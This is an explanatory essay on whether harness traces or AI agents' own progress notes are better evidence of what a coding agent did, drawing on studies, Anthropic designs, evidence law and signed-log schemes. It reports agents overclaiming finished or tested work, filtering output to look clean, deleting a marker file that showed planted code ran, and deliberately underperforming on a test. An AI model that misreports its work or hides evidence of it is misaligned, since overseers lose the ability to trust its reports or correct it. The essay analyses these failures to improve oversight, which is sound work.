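# Harness records and agents' own progress notes as evidence of what an AI agent did

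## The two kinds of record and who writes them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. It can open files, run commands and search the web for minutes or hours without a person approving each step. Software engineers were the main early users. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its agent Claude Code. The paper also cites a survey from early 2026 in which a fifth of quantitative social scientists regularly used a coding agent.

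An agent's work leaves two kinds of record. The software that runs the model keeps the harness record, a file of the messages, the commands requested and the results that came back. Engineers also call this a trace or transcript. The model writes the other kind, agent-written notes, which include progress files, ticked checklists, handoff notes and the final report to the user. The two differ greatly in size. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real programming sessions and found a median of 59 logged actions per session and a median of four claims in the closing report.

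The two kinds of record also conflict fairly often. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated. When the records conflict, somebody has to decide which one to trust on the disputed claim, and that decision depends a good deal on how each record was written.

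### From a request to a stored entry

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the model as a learned function from a context to an output, meaning it takes in text (or images) and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a file. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, so anything that should affect its next output must be in the text it receives. Its context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

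The harness is every part of an agent except the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, adopts the formula "agent = model + harness", which became popular early in 2026. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may use and where the work is saved. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it as the code that both calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened.

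To run tests, for example, the model outputs a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes how one harness handles this. The harness assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and examines the output. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the conversation. The harness then checks whether the conversation has grown past a set threshold and repeats the cycle.

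Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reduces the middle of this loop to one line, `execute(name, input) → string`. A tool's name and an input go in, and a string of text comes back. Failures come back the same way. If the container in which the commands run dies, the harness catches the failure as a tool-call error and hands that to the model. Meanwhile the harness writes each event to a log that sits outside both the harness and the container, so that after a crash a fresh harness can read the log and resume from the last event. (Anthropic uses the word "session" for this log. Most writers mean the run itself: one continuous stretch of work that starts from a fresh context.)

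For the test run, the model chooses the command and the harness runs it. The test program prints its output and returns an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and the harness records both in an entry. Once the model has issued the call, it has no part in whether the entry exists or what it contains.

### A line in a progress file

Agents write notes mostly because the context window fills up. Anthropic's event log may hold everything from a six-hour run, but the model cannot process it all at once, and the usual remedies add more text written by the model. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. In a context reset, described in an Anthropic engineer's account of building applications with agents, the harness clears the window and starts a new agent, which continues from a structured handoff left by the previous one.

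A conference write-up by AI Engineer lists the files in one such arrangement: a progress file, a feature list that flags whether each feature passes its tests, a start-up script and a Git repository, which tracks versions of the code. The designers put the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, partly because their models were less likely to overwrite it. This choice implies that the agent was able to overwrite the list.

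The developer's instructions may tell the agent to keep the progress file current, but nothing automatically adds a line when the tests finish. A line appears when the model outputs a "write file" tool call with a path and some text as the input. The harness carries out the call and returns a string confirming that the write succeeded, but nothing in the loop checks whether the text is accurate. The model's output determines whether and when a line is written and how it is worded, and a later call can reword or delete it.

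A note is therefore a self-report, however much it looks like a log. A model can type a timestamp, a ticked box, or `"passes": true`. Some harnesses give the agent a task-list tool, which makes its notes look even more like a log because each call leaves a machine-readable entry in the harness record. A status of "completed" in that entry still means only that the model sent the word "completed". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 24,066 calls to two such tools in 1,211 sessions. Agents are also not neutral about their own work. The engineer at Anthropic reports that when asked to evaluate it, they tend to praise it confidently, even when a human would call it mediocre.

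Nearly any entry can be classified by what caused it to be written, who chose its content, and who can alter it afterwards. The harness's code caused the stored test result to be written, the test program supplied its content, and any person or process with write access to the harness's file storage can alter it. The model both caused the progress line to be written and chose its content, and any agent working in that folder can change it.

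In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate how a record is produced from how well it is protected against modification. They found few reports of traces protected in a way that would expose tampering. Dai and colleagues classify each passage in a record by author, as the agent's own narration, tool output that the harness filed, or material from a party outside the harness.

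Whether an agent can alter a record depends on where the file is stored. Dai and colleagues note that aider, an open-source coding agent, saves its chat history in the workspace, the folder where the agent edits code. Anthropic's log is stored outside the agent's working environment. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows what can happen to evidence inside a workspace. In its experiment, a planted file took the place of a module that a program expected to load, and the planted code left a marker file if it ran. In one trial the agent deleted the marker after the code had run, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. The experimenters knew the code had run in those two trials only from file-system logs kept independently of the agent. Such a log is an environment record, made where actions take effect. In another trial the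 planted code never ran, but the agent saved its own report at the marker's path.

### The date parser

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a date parser, the part of a program that turns text such as "3 May 2026" into a date. The project has 43 tests. Here is the harness record, in order, beside the agent's progress file.

| Harness record | Progress file |
|---|---|
| Tool call: edit the parser | |
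| Tool call: run the test suite | |
| Result: 2 of 43 tests failed, exit code 1 | |
| Tool call: edit the parser again | |
| Tool call: write a line to the progress file | "[x] parser fixed, all tests pass" |

A reader can check the note by looking for the test run it describes. The record contains one test run, which came before the second edit and ended in two failures. That result neither supports nor refutes the note, because the agent had changed the parser again by the time it wrote the note. The second edit may have fixed both failures, or it may have fixed one and broken five other tests.

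The claim is therefore unsupported, but not necessarily false. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their coding, separating claims that conflict with applicable evidence from claims that go further than the records support. They also apply a check to a claim only if the check concerns the same object, under the same conditions and in the same state. Anyone who has the saved code can run the 43 tests to find out whether the claim was true. If all 43 pass, it was true, but the agent still had no grounds for it when it wrote the progress file.

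If the agent had instead written "re-ran the suite after the second edit, 43 passed", it would have reported an action that does not appear in the record. That would be an overclaim, meaning a statement by an agent that it did work which its own record shows it did not do. This inference depends on the record being complete, which is not guaranteed. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted tool calls that it had refused to carry out. The record also needs careful reading, because a test suite can run inside another command. If a project is set up to run its tests at every commit, for instance, the result appears under an entry that does not mention tests.

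Real cases look much the same. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 claims with the logs by hand. One report included the sentence "All tests pass." Its log recorded twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files, so no test program ever started.

A deployment that Yang and colleagues examined is closer to the date parser example, because the good result was real but belonged to the wrong version. The agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was for an older commit, and later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. Of the 339 disputed claims they classified, twelve credited real work or results from one version to another. Such mistakes are hard to catch from the note alone because the evidence it refers to is real.

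### Entries with two authors

Plenty of entries are neither pure record nor pure note. The three questions still work on them, provided one asks about each part separately.

The two kinds of record are easiest to tell apart in a Git commit. When an agent commits its changes, Git computes the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files, and the agent writes the commit message. A message such as "Fix parser, all tests pass" is therefore only as reliable as the same words in a progress file, while the diff is good evidence of what changed. An agent can replace a commit with an amended one, but the new commit gets a different identifier, so anyone who kept the old identifier can tell that the commit was replaced.

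The diff also doesn't prove that a change reached the right place. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The commit was sound, but the agent had pushed it to the main repository, while the pull request (the proposal for the project to accept the change) tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts.

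A log file printed by the agent's own script is easier to misread. Suppose the agent in the invented example writes and runs a small script that ends by printing "43/43 passed". The harness records that line as tool output, just as it would record a result from the real test program. The line may report a count that the script computed, or it may be fixed text that prints whatever happened. To find out which, a reader has to check the script, which the harness record normally contains because the agent created it through a tool call.

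The model can also shape genuine output by choosing which lines reach the record. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, with a command that kept only the lines containing "Checked". The record showed this line from Biome's output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line shows that Biome checked the files, but not that it found no errors, and a later run found a formatting error.

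Test output pasted into a note is often a faithful copy, but the model has reproduced it word by word and could have trimmed it, mistyped it or taken it from an earlier run. It is sensible to treat the pasted text as a pointer to the matching result in the harness record, and to rely on that result after checking which version of the code it concerns. Output that the agent directs straight into a file is better evidence because the test program supplies the content, although the model still chose to create the file and can edit it later.

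Numbers deserve the same suspicion as pasted text, because a figure in a status file looks like a measurement. One agent in the Yang collection created four new to-do files and reported that pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held only 10. When the user asked how the total had jumped, the agent listed the files, counted again, and had to correct the wrong count in STATE.md, a project file.

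### The agent's words inside the harness record

A harness record is full of self-reports, because the harness stores the conversation and the model wrote much of it. In the invented example, the full text of "[x] parser fixed, all tests pass" appears in the harness record as the input to the last tool call. Someone who searches the record for "all tests pass" will find the phrase and may think the record confirms the note, when it shows only that the agent wrote it.

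Dai and colleagues print two neighbouring lines from a real record in which this happens. The first is a tool message that a test file was unchanged. In the second, the agent restates this as "All checks pass". The same harness automatically saved both lines to the same file. Under their rule for such passages, "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said", the tool message is evidence about the test file, but the agent's sentence is evidence only of what the agent said.

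The fact that an agent said something can itself be useful evidence. If a user complains that the agent never mentioned a risk, a stored message that mentions it settles the complaint. The position of a statement in the sequence also shows what results the agent had received when it made the statement, which is how the date-parser note was discredited. Dai and colleagues account for this when they score how well readers use evidence. They kept a separate log of the traffic with the model, outside the harness. A row of that log containing the agent's words counts as support when the question is which steps the agent took, but only as narration when the question is what was wrong with the code and whether the agent fixed it.

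Telling the two kinds of record apart requires knowing the file format. SWE-agent's records have an "observation" field for what came back from a tool, and separate fields for the model's thoughts, responses and actions. In the records of mini-swe-agent, a smaller relative, the role attached to each message shows the difference. Aider's chat log is plain text, and the two are much harder to separate there. Dai and colleagues began with a rule that any line opening with ">" came from something other than the agent. When they checked, all 685 such lines were status messages, echoed prompts, filenames, declined commands or markers from the model's own edits, and none was the output of a command. They also had models read these records. When those lines were counted as narration, the share of one model's aider citations that rested on anything beyond the agent's word fell from 66% to 26%.

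## The case for agents' notes as the working record

Many developers build long-running agents around agent-written notes, even though those notes are self-reports, because an agent that takes over unfinished work can use only what fits in its context window. Someone investigating a failed run, by contrast, can spend days on the harness record. On this view, the notes should be the working record, which the next session continues from, and the harness record is for crashes and debugging.

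The argument starts from the model's lack of memory between sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing from the previous shift. The saved code preserves some of the project's state, but a half-finished function doesn't show what its author intended, which fixes had already failed, or whether anyone has run it.

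The harness record contains most of that, but it is very long. When Anthropic announced new tools for managing context, it said developers had to choose between cutting their agents' transcripts and accepting worse performance. A larger context window only delays the problem. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that models perform worse well before it is full.

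An agent can write in a one-sentence note that two approaches failed and why, while a reader of the harness record would have to work this out from hundreds of lines of commands and output. Notes can also include the agent's plan, its reason for dropping an approach and its doubts about its own fix. These appear only in the model's words, not in tool results, so anyone who wants to know them has to rely on the agent's account.

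Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, write that their team's handoffs at Anthropic contain a timestamped work log and a general description of the project and its files. The log covers what the agent tried, what bug turned up and whether the fix worked. An agent doesn't have to read all its notes at once. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, edit and delete files in a memory directory and read them back when it needs them.

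### Anthropic's design of November 2025

The design was meant to fix two failures. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Opus 4.5 short requests, such as to build a clone of the company's chat site, claude.ai, and ran it in a loop across many context windows. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway, which left the next session with a half-built, undocumented feature. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application existed, and declare the job done. Compaction didn't solve this because its summaries did not always pass on clear instructions.

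The remedy was the set of files listed earlier, which the first session creates and later sessions keep up to date. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, runs under a special prompt. It writes the start-up script, `init.sh`, and the progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, and makes the first Git commit. Then it expands the user's request into a feature list, which had more than 200 items for the claude.ai clone.

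Each item has a description, test steps and a field called `passes`, which the initializer sets to false. One item requires the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation. Its five steps run from opening the main interface to checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar.

Every item on the list starts as failing, so a feature counts as unfinished until a session marks it as passing. If a session crashes before it updates the list, the feature it was building still shows as failing, and the worst likely result is that a later session repeats some work. This default doesn't protect against a session that marks a feature as passing too early.

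All later sessions use a second prompt, for the coding agent. The model's tools, system prompt and harness stay the same, so the two "agents" differ only in their opening instructions. The second prompt instructs the coding agent to change only the `passes` field and calls it "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Like the choice of JSON, this discourages such edits but doesn't prevent them.

A coding session begins with a fixed routine:

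1. Print the working directory, to confirm which folder the agent may edit.
2. Read the progress file and the recent Git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that does not yet pass.
4. Start the server with `init.sh` and test the basic functions before writing any new code.

For the claude.ai clone, the last step was to open a chat in a browser, send a message and get a reply. If the previous session had left the application broken, the agent would find out then and could repair it first. It then worked on a single feature, tested it, committed the code with a descriptive message and added a summary to the progress file. A later session could use the commits to undo a bad change and return to a working version.

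Without explicit instructions, Claude tested features poorly. It would mark a feature as complete after running unit tests or sending a few requests to the server, and miss that the feature did not work for a user. Anthropic reports that testing improved dramatically when it gave Claude a browser automation tool and told it to test as a person would, but gives no figures. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

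The design includes some checking, because a new session tests the application before it adds anything. But that test covers only basic functions, and the list has 200 features, so the only evidence for most of the `true` values is the report of the session that set them.

Other designs rely less on the agent's own account. Osmani describes the Ralph loop, a popular design where a short shell script picks a task, calls the agent, runs the tests, appends what happened to `progress.txt` and updates the task list. The agent still starts each round with no memory and reads its state from files. But because the script runs the tests, their results can determine whether a task is marked complete.

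### What the 2026 design changed

In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a successor with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it by clicking through the running program in a browser. In the first version, the generator worked in sprints. Before each one, it exchanged files with the evaluator until they agreed on what would count as done. For one sprint of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. If the work fell below a set threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the sprint failed and the generator got the work back with comments.

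The agent that did the work therefore no longer decided whether the work was finished. When one agent built the game program alone, the result looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. But early evaluators would still find real bugs, decide they were not serious and approve the work.

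The new design also stopped clearing the context between sessions. The older harness cleared it because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit, which engineers call context anxiety. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so the engineer ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. Prabaker placed this change one model later, at Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. In a trial on a music program, the generator worked coherently for over two hours, but the evaluator still found that a record button captured no sound.

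One could read this history as evidence against the position. In its account of Managed Agents, Anthropic warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Progress files may be only a workaround for models that lose track of where they are in a task.

The continuous session removed the handoff between sessions, but it seems to have left most of the reliance on model-written text in place, because after compaction the model still works from its own account of what it did. Prabaker and Wilson warn that compaction summaries lose information and can drift. The redesign also kept the shared files, since agents with separate contexts need some way to exchange specifications and criticism.

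A note can be preferable to a trace for reasons besides length. When Prabaker and Wilson were asked whether the evaluator should receive the generator's traces, Prabaker said the team had tried this and preferred a structured handoff. A trace includes the generator's reasoning, which can pass its mistaken confidence on to the evaluator. But the same team reads the whole trace to find out why an agent went wrong, because a summary can leave out the observation that made a bad action look reasonable.

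### The Handoff Debt experiment

Anthropic's accounts come from engineering practice and don't isolate the effect of the notes. KC and Budathoki isolated that effect in *Handoff Debt* (2026) by interrupting agents partway through a task and varying what the next agent received. They define handoff debt as the extra effort a successor spends because it lacks an adequate account of its predecessor's work.

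The experiment used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that scores a fix by running tests the agent has not seen. The tasks came from the difficulty tiers between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and the experimenters stopped it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed check. Every task had the first two stopping points and 31 also had the third, for a total of 181 handoff points.

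At each point they froze the repository and gave it to a successor in four ways. The repository-only view contained the files and the original task. The raw-trace view added the predecessor's event log up to the interruption. The summary-notes view replaced the log with a free-form summary that the predecessor's model wrote from it. The structured-notes view used a form with fixed fields instead. The successors were Qwen3.6-27B again, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B, all small enough to run on the experimenters' own hardware. The experiment had 2,172 runs in total.

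The table gives medians for agent events (each model action or tool result counts as one) and for total prompt tokens used during the takeover. The p-value is the chance of a difference in solved tasks at least this large if the added context had no effect.

| Successor and view | Agent events | Prompt tokens | Solved | p-value against repository only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, repository only | 99 | 1.63M | 46.4% | |
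| Qwen, raw trace | 41 (−59%) | 811k (−50%) | 52.5% | 0.035 |
| Qwen, summary notes | 53 (−46%) | 602k (−63%) | 51.4% | 0.093 |
| Qwen, structured notes | 55 (−44%) | 660k (−60%) | 50.8% | 0.134 |
| Gemma, repository only | 49 | 738k | 42.5% | |
| Gemma, raw trace | 21 (−57%) | 300k (−59%) | 49.2% | 0.029 |
| Gemma, summary notes | 33 (−33%) | 319k (−57%) | 44.2% | 0.678 |
| Gemma, structured notes | 39 (−20%) | 317k (−57%) | 43.6% | 0.815 |
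| Devstral, repository only | 175 | 3.94M | 34.3% | |
| Devstral, raw trace | 73 (−58%) | 1.66M (−58%) | 49.2% | below 0.001 |
| Devstral, summary notes | 123 (−30%) | 2.30M (−42%) | 43.6% | 0.005 |
| Devstral, structured notes | 125 (−29%) | 2.30M (−42%) | 44.8% | below 0.001 |

The savings in effort are large and look reliable. Notes cut median events by 20 to 46% and prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. When KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, the reductions in events held up. They also ran a larger version, with 510 handoff points and 6,120 runs, in which all three models took turns as predecessor. Raw traces reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings, and notes achieved most of the same reduction. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes, but that number is probably small next to the hundreds of thousands of tokens saved per takeover.

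The evidence that notes help agents solve more tasks is much weaker. Only Devstral clearly solved more tasks with notes, and the gains for Qwen and Gemma were not statistically significant. The experimenters also made nine comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the gains those two models made with raw traces would not remain significant after a standard correction.

A good part of Devstral's gain from summary notes came from breaking finished work less often. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests, and the successor had only to avoid breaking it. Devstral ended with a passing solution in 77.0% of these cases with the repository alone and in 98.4% with summary notes. That accounts for 13 of the net 17 extra tasks it solved with summary notes. On the 110 handoffs where work remained, summary notes raised its success rate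 only from 13.6% to 16.4%, and Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none. A note that wrongly described the work as finished might well discourage a successor from changing the code just as much.

### Was the trace too long?

The median first prompt was 87,000 characters long with a raw trace, compared with 9,800 with summary notes and 10,000 with structured notes. The repository-only prompt was already 7,200 characters, so the notes added fewer than 3,000. The argument for notes predicts this reduction in prompt length.

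Yet at this scale the raw trace was short enough to hand over, and successors that received it needed the fewest events and solved the most tasks, whichever model took over. Handing over notes used fewer total tokens than handing over the trace for Qwen, about the same for Gemma and considerably more for Devstral.

Defenders of notes can fairly answer that the scale was small. The interruptions came early in each task, and 87,000 characters is only about 20,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token. A six-hour run would produce far more. KC and Budathoki expect that replaying the full history becomes impractical in longer work. This is plausible, but their experiment did not reach that length; the largest first prompt in the raw-trace condition was 471,000 characters.

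They did not test having the harness leave the trace on disk for the successor to search, much as Anthropic's memory tool lets a model read its notes on demand. That would avoid the huge first prompt. But the successor would have to know what to search for, and an agent that doesn't know an earlier fix failed has no reason to look for the failure. A short note that points to places in the trace might work better than the note or the trace alone.

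The most useful record differed from issue to issue. On one issue in Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded, in 43 events. On another Sphinx issue, only the successor with the structured notes produced a fix. Those notes included the bug, the relevant test, and the predecessor's uncertainty about its partial repair. On an issue in pytest, a testing tool, the successors with the trace and the free-form summary both succeeded. The successor with the structured notes failed, and its notes were unclear about whether the code had passed its checks.

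### Usefulness and truth

One objection is that a note can be useful without being true. KC and Budathoki measured whether successors finished the task and how much effort it took, but did not score the notes for accuracy. Suppose an agent identifies the right file in its notes and also writes that all tests pass, when nobody has run them. The successor may save an hour by going straight to that file, and the run will count in favour of notes.

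Defenders can accept this because their position doesn't require notes to be fully accurate. A successor can treat a note as a set of leads and check the ones that matter. In the experiment, every takeover prompt described handoff details as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and told the successor to verify important claims against the repository. Because every run included that instruction, the results can't show how successors would have done without it. When KC and Budathoki inspected runs by hand, they found that some successors still trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and kept following an unproductive path, which is one way errors in notes reach later sessions.

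The model wrote only part of the structured notes. The experimenters' code filled in seven fields from the logs and the frozen repository. These included the changed source files, the latest test command, the evidence it produced and the outcome of any check after the latest edit. The model wrote the other seven, including its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step.

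This division would have helped with the invented date parser, where the agent edited the code again after its only test run. A program that looked for a test result after the last edit would have found none, and the form would have shown this beside the agent's claim. The next session could then have spotted the problem without opening the trace.

In the experiment, though, structured notes did not clearly outperform free-form summaries. Solved rates differed by about one percentage point or less for each successor. One of the mechanical fields labelled the state of the work, for example as unresolved, and KC and Budathoki use similar labels elsewhere for whether the code passes the official tests. If the field drew on those tests, it gave successors information that no working agent would have. The free-form summaries had no such field and did about as well, so that information probably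 doesn't explain the main result.

Notes in everyday use are probably worse than the ones in this experiment. A model wrote KC and Budathoki's summaries in a separate step, working from the event log. An agent that updates a progress file during a long run works from whatever is left in its context, which may already be a compacted summary. The mechanical fields depend even more directly on the log, so a developer who wants them has to keep the harness record at least until the handoff.

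## The case for the harness record over the agent's account

KC and Budathoki measured how quickly a successor could finish another agent's work. But a user reading a final report, or an engineer who has to explain a failed deployment, wants to know whether the agent did what it reported doing. Defenders of the second position hold that, on this question, the harness record should prevail over anything the agent wrote. They need not think that agents lie, because the argument applies equally to an agent that reports only what it believes.

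### The self-report argument

1. The model that did the work also wrote the note.
2. A mistaken belief that shaped the work will usually shape the note too.
3. An entry appears in the notes only if the model chose to write it.
4. Timestamps, ticks and fixed fields change none of this, because the model fills them in as well.
5. The harness stores an entry for each tool call whatever the model would have preferred, and the tool supplies the result.
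6. So when a note and a stored tool result disagree about what the agent did, the tool result should prevail.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose the agent fixing the date parser believes that the project writes dates month first, when it writes them day first. The agent edits the code to match its belief and then notes "[x] parser reads dates in the project's format". The note matches the work, but this isn't evidence that the work is correct, because both came from the same belief. A separate reviewer who misses one error in ten would still have a good chance of noticing the mistake, whereas the agent can report only the errors it has recognised.

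A stored test result avoids this problem if somebody else wrote the tests. The project's own 43 tests will fail on a date like 3/5/2026 whatever the agent believes. If the agent wrote the tests itself, they may contain the same mistake, in which case the harness will record 43 passes. Premise 5 therefore guarantees less than it may seem to. The harness record would at least show that the agent had written the tests, so a reader would know to discount the result.

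Premise 3 is about omissions. If a progress file mentions no failed test run, either no run failed or the agent didn't write about one. If the harness stores every call, a harness record with no failed run is much better evidence that none occurred.

As for premise 4, recording a claim in a fixed field such as `"passes": true` doesn't give the agent better grounds for it, and can remove information. An agent that suspects its fix is incomplete can write "probably works" in free text, but it can't express that doubt in a true/false field.

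The conclusion covers only what the agent did. The agent's plans and its reasons for dropping an approach still have to come from its own words, as defenders of notes point out.

### Notes made at the time

The best objection is that the argument treats all notes alike. A progress line written just after a test run deserves more trust than a final report written hours later. When the agent writes the progress line, the test result is still in its context window, but by the final report it may be working from a compacted summary. The agent also doesn't yet know how the task will turn out, so it can't adjust the line to suit the outcome. And if it writes a line after every run, it records the failures along with the successes, which answers much of premise 3.

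Notes written promptly protect against forgetting and hindsight, but not against a mistaken belief, which the agent holds as firmly while acting as afterward. In the original date-parser example, the agent wrote "all tests pass" straight after its second edit, even though the result showing two failures was only a few lines back in its context.

Routine is harder to assess. A bank clerk's ledger is reliable partly because other people depend on it. The cash has to balance at the end of the day, and a customer will complain about a missing deposit. An agent's routine is usually a sentence in its prompt. The agent may follow it after forty test runs and skip the forty-first, and nothing in the notes will show the omission. A developer can prevent this by having a script write the line after each run, as in the Ralph loop. The routine is then dependable because the model is no longer responsible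 for it, but the line is no longer an agent-written note.

The objection does justify trusting some notes more than others. If a progress line and the final report conflict on a detail that no tool result bears on, the progress line is probably more reliable.

### How courts treat similar statements

Courts have long had to decide how to treat people's accounts of their own conduct. In the United States, the main text is the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which the U.S. House of Representatives publishes in an official edition, with amendments up to December 2024. These rules govern whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, and a judge or jury then decides how much to believe it. They are useful here mainly for the reasoning behind them.

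Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, according to the definition reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*. Courts exclude it unless a rule or statute lets it in. Under one rule, a party may use its opponent's earlier statements against that opponent, but it can't use the rule to bring in its own, as teaching notes from Indiana University explain. A builder who emails "the wiring is finished and safe" can't rely on this rule to offer the email as proof of safety, but if he emails "I never checked the wiring", the customer can offer that against him. An agent's final report is like the first email when the company that runs the agent offers it in its own defence.

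Business records are the closest legal parallel to the routine note. Rule 803(6) admits a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, if the business kept it in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. But the rule does not admit the record if the opponent shows that the source of the information or the way the business prepared the record makes it untrustworthy. An opponent of an agent's note would raise the agent's known tendency to report success too readily.

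A progress file that matches an agent's final report adds little support to it. The law allows similar support in narrow circumstances. Under Rule 801(d)(1)(B), which Indiana University also reproduces, a witness's earlier statement can answer a charge that the witness recently invented the story or recently acquired a motive to tell it. But the statement helps only if the witness made it before the motive arose. An agent's early notes can't meet that condition, because any tendency to report success that the model acquired in training was present before the run began.

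Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, so machine-generated data, such as the exit code a test program prints, is not hearsay. The court instead considers whether the machine works, which a party can show under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process and demonstrating that it produces accurate results. Read literally, though, Rule 801's definition also leaves out the agent's final report, because a language model isn't a person.

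The reasons for distrusting hearsay are more useful here than its definition. A speaker may have misperceived an event, forgotten part of it, described it badly or lied, and the other side can't cross-examine an absent speaker. An agent's report can go wrong in much the same ways. An exit code can mislead for other reasons, such as a badly written test or a misconfigured machine, and an engineer can look for those by running the program again.

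Under Rule 805, also in the Indiana University materials, a court must find separate grounds for admitting a record and any statement quoted in it. Dai and colleagues' rule for an agent's sentences inside a harness record works on the same principle.

### Why an admission of failure deserves more credit

Another rule of evidence, 804(b)(3), allows a court to hear a statement that damages the interests of the person who made it, if that person is unavailable. The rationale is that a reasonable person would make such a statement only if they believed it to be true. Whether an agent has interests is debatable, but the same reasoning applies as long as the agent's mistakes mostly run in one direction.

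For example, suppose an agent completes 700 of 1,000 tasks. It reports success on 98% of the tasks it completes and 40% of the tasks it fails.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed (700) | 686 | 14 |
| Task failed (300) | 120 | 180 |
| Share of these reports that are correct | 85% | 93% |

A user who had not seen the agent's report would put the chance of success at 70%. A report of success raises that only to 85%, because such a report is about 2.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure (0.98 ÷ 0.40). A report of failure raises the chance of failure from 30% to 93%, since it is 30 times as likely after a failure as after a success (0.60 ÷ 0.02).

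The result depends on false admissions being rare. The Anthropic engineer's observation that agents praise mediocre work suggests that they are, at least in ordinary use, but there are exceptions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a log in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer wrongly on purpose. A model that is deliberately underperforming has a reason to report failure, so its admissions deserve no special credit.

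The extra credibility also applies only to what the agent admits. "One test still fails, the other 42 pass" is good evidence that the one test fails, but the claim about the other 42 is ordinary self-report. A user who believes a false admission wastes some time on an unnecessary check, while a user who believes a false claim of success may ship broken code. It is therefore reasonable to hold a release just because the agent reports a problem, but to check the harness record before releasing anything when the agent reports none.

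### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The argument assumes a harness record that the agent has not edited. A chat history saved in the agent's own workspace, like aider's, doesn't guarantee that. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe a design that would. Both work at JFrog, a company that sells storage for software packages and builds, and the paper sets out the components without reporting them in operation. For a coding agent, the design works like this:

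1. The harness emits an event at each step, such as a prompt, the start of a tool call, its result or the agent's reply. A program called a collector receives these through event hooks, the points at which a harness lets outside code run. It writes each event to a session log with an identifier and a time.
2. The operator keeps the log store and the signing key where none of the agent's tools can reach them.
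3. Once somebody commits the code, the collector computes a digest of each log with SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length string. Changing a single character of the log produces a different string.
4. The collector writes a statement that identifies the commit, the logs and their digests, the harness and the accountable person. It signs this statement with the key.
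5. Before the code moves on to production, a separate program called a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement concerns this commit, fetches the logs and recomputes their digests. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the gate blocks the code.

Step 2 is the most important one for the self-report argument. Kainan and Hershman trust the collector and refuse to treat a transcript that the agent can rewrite as reliable input. The digests and the signature instead guard against someone changing a log afterwards. They can't stop anyone from deleting a log, so the gate has to treat a missing log as a failure. On GitHub, a "skipped" or "neutral" result satisfies a required check, so a gate there must report an outright failure when it finds no evidence.

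Besides using event hooks, the collector can read the transcript the harness already keeps, or run as a proxy that records what passes between the agent and its model and tools. A proxy works even if the harness doesn't emit events. With any of these methods, the collector records only the calls that reach it.

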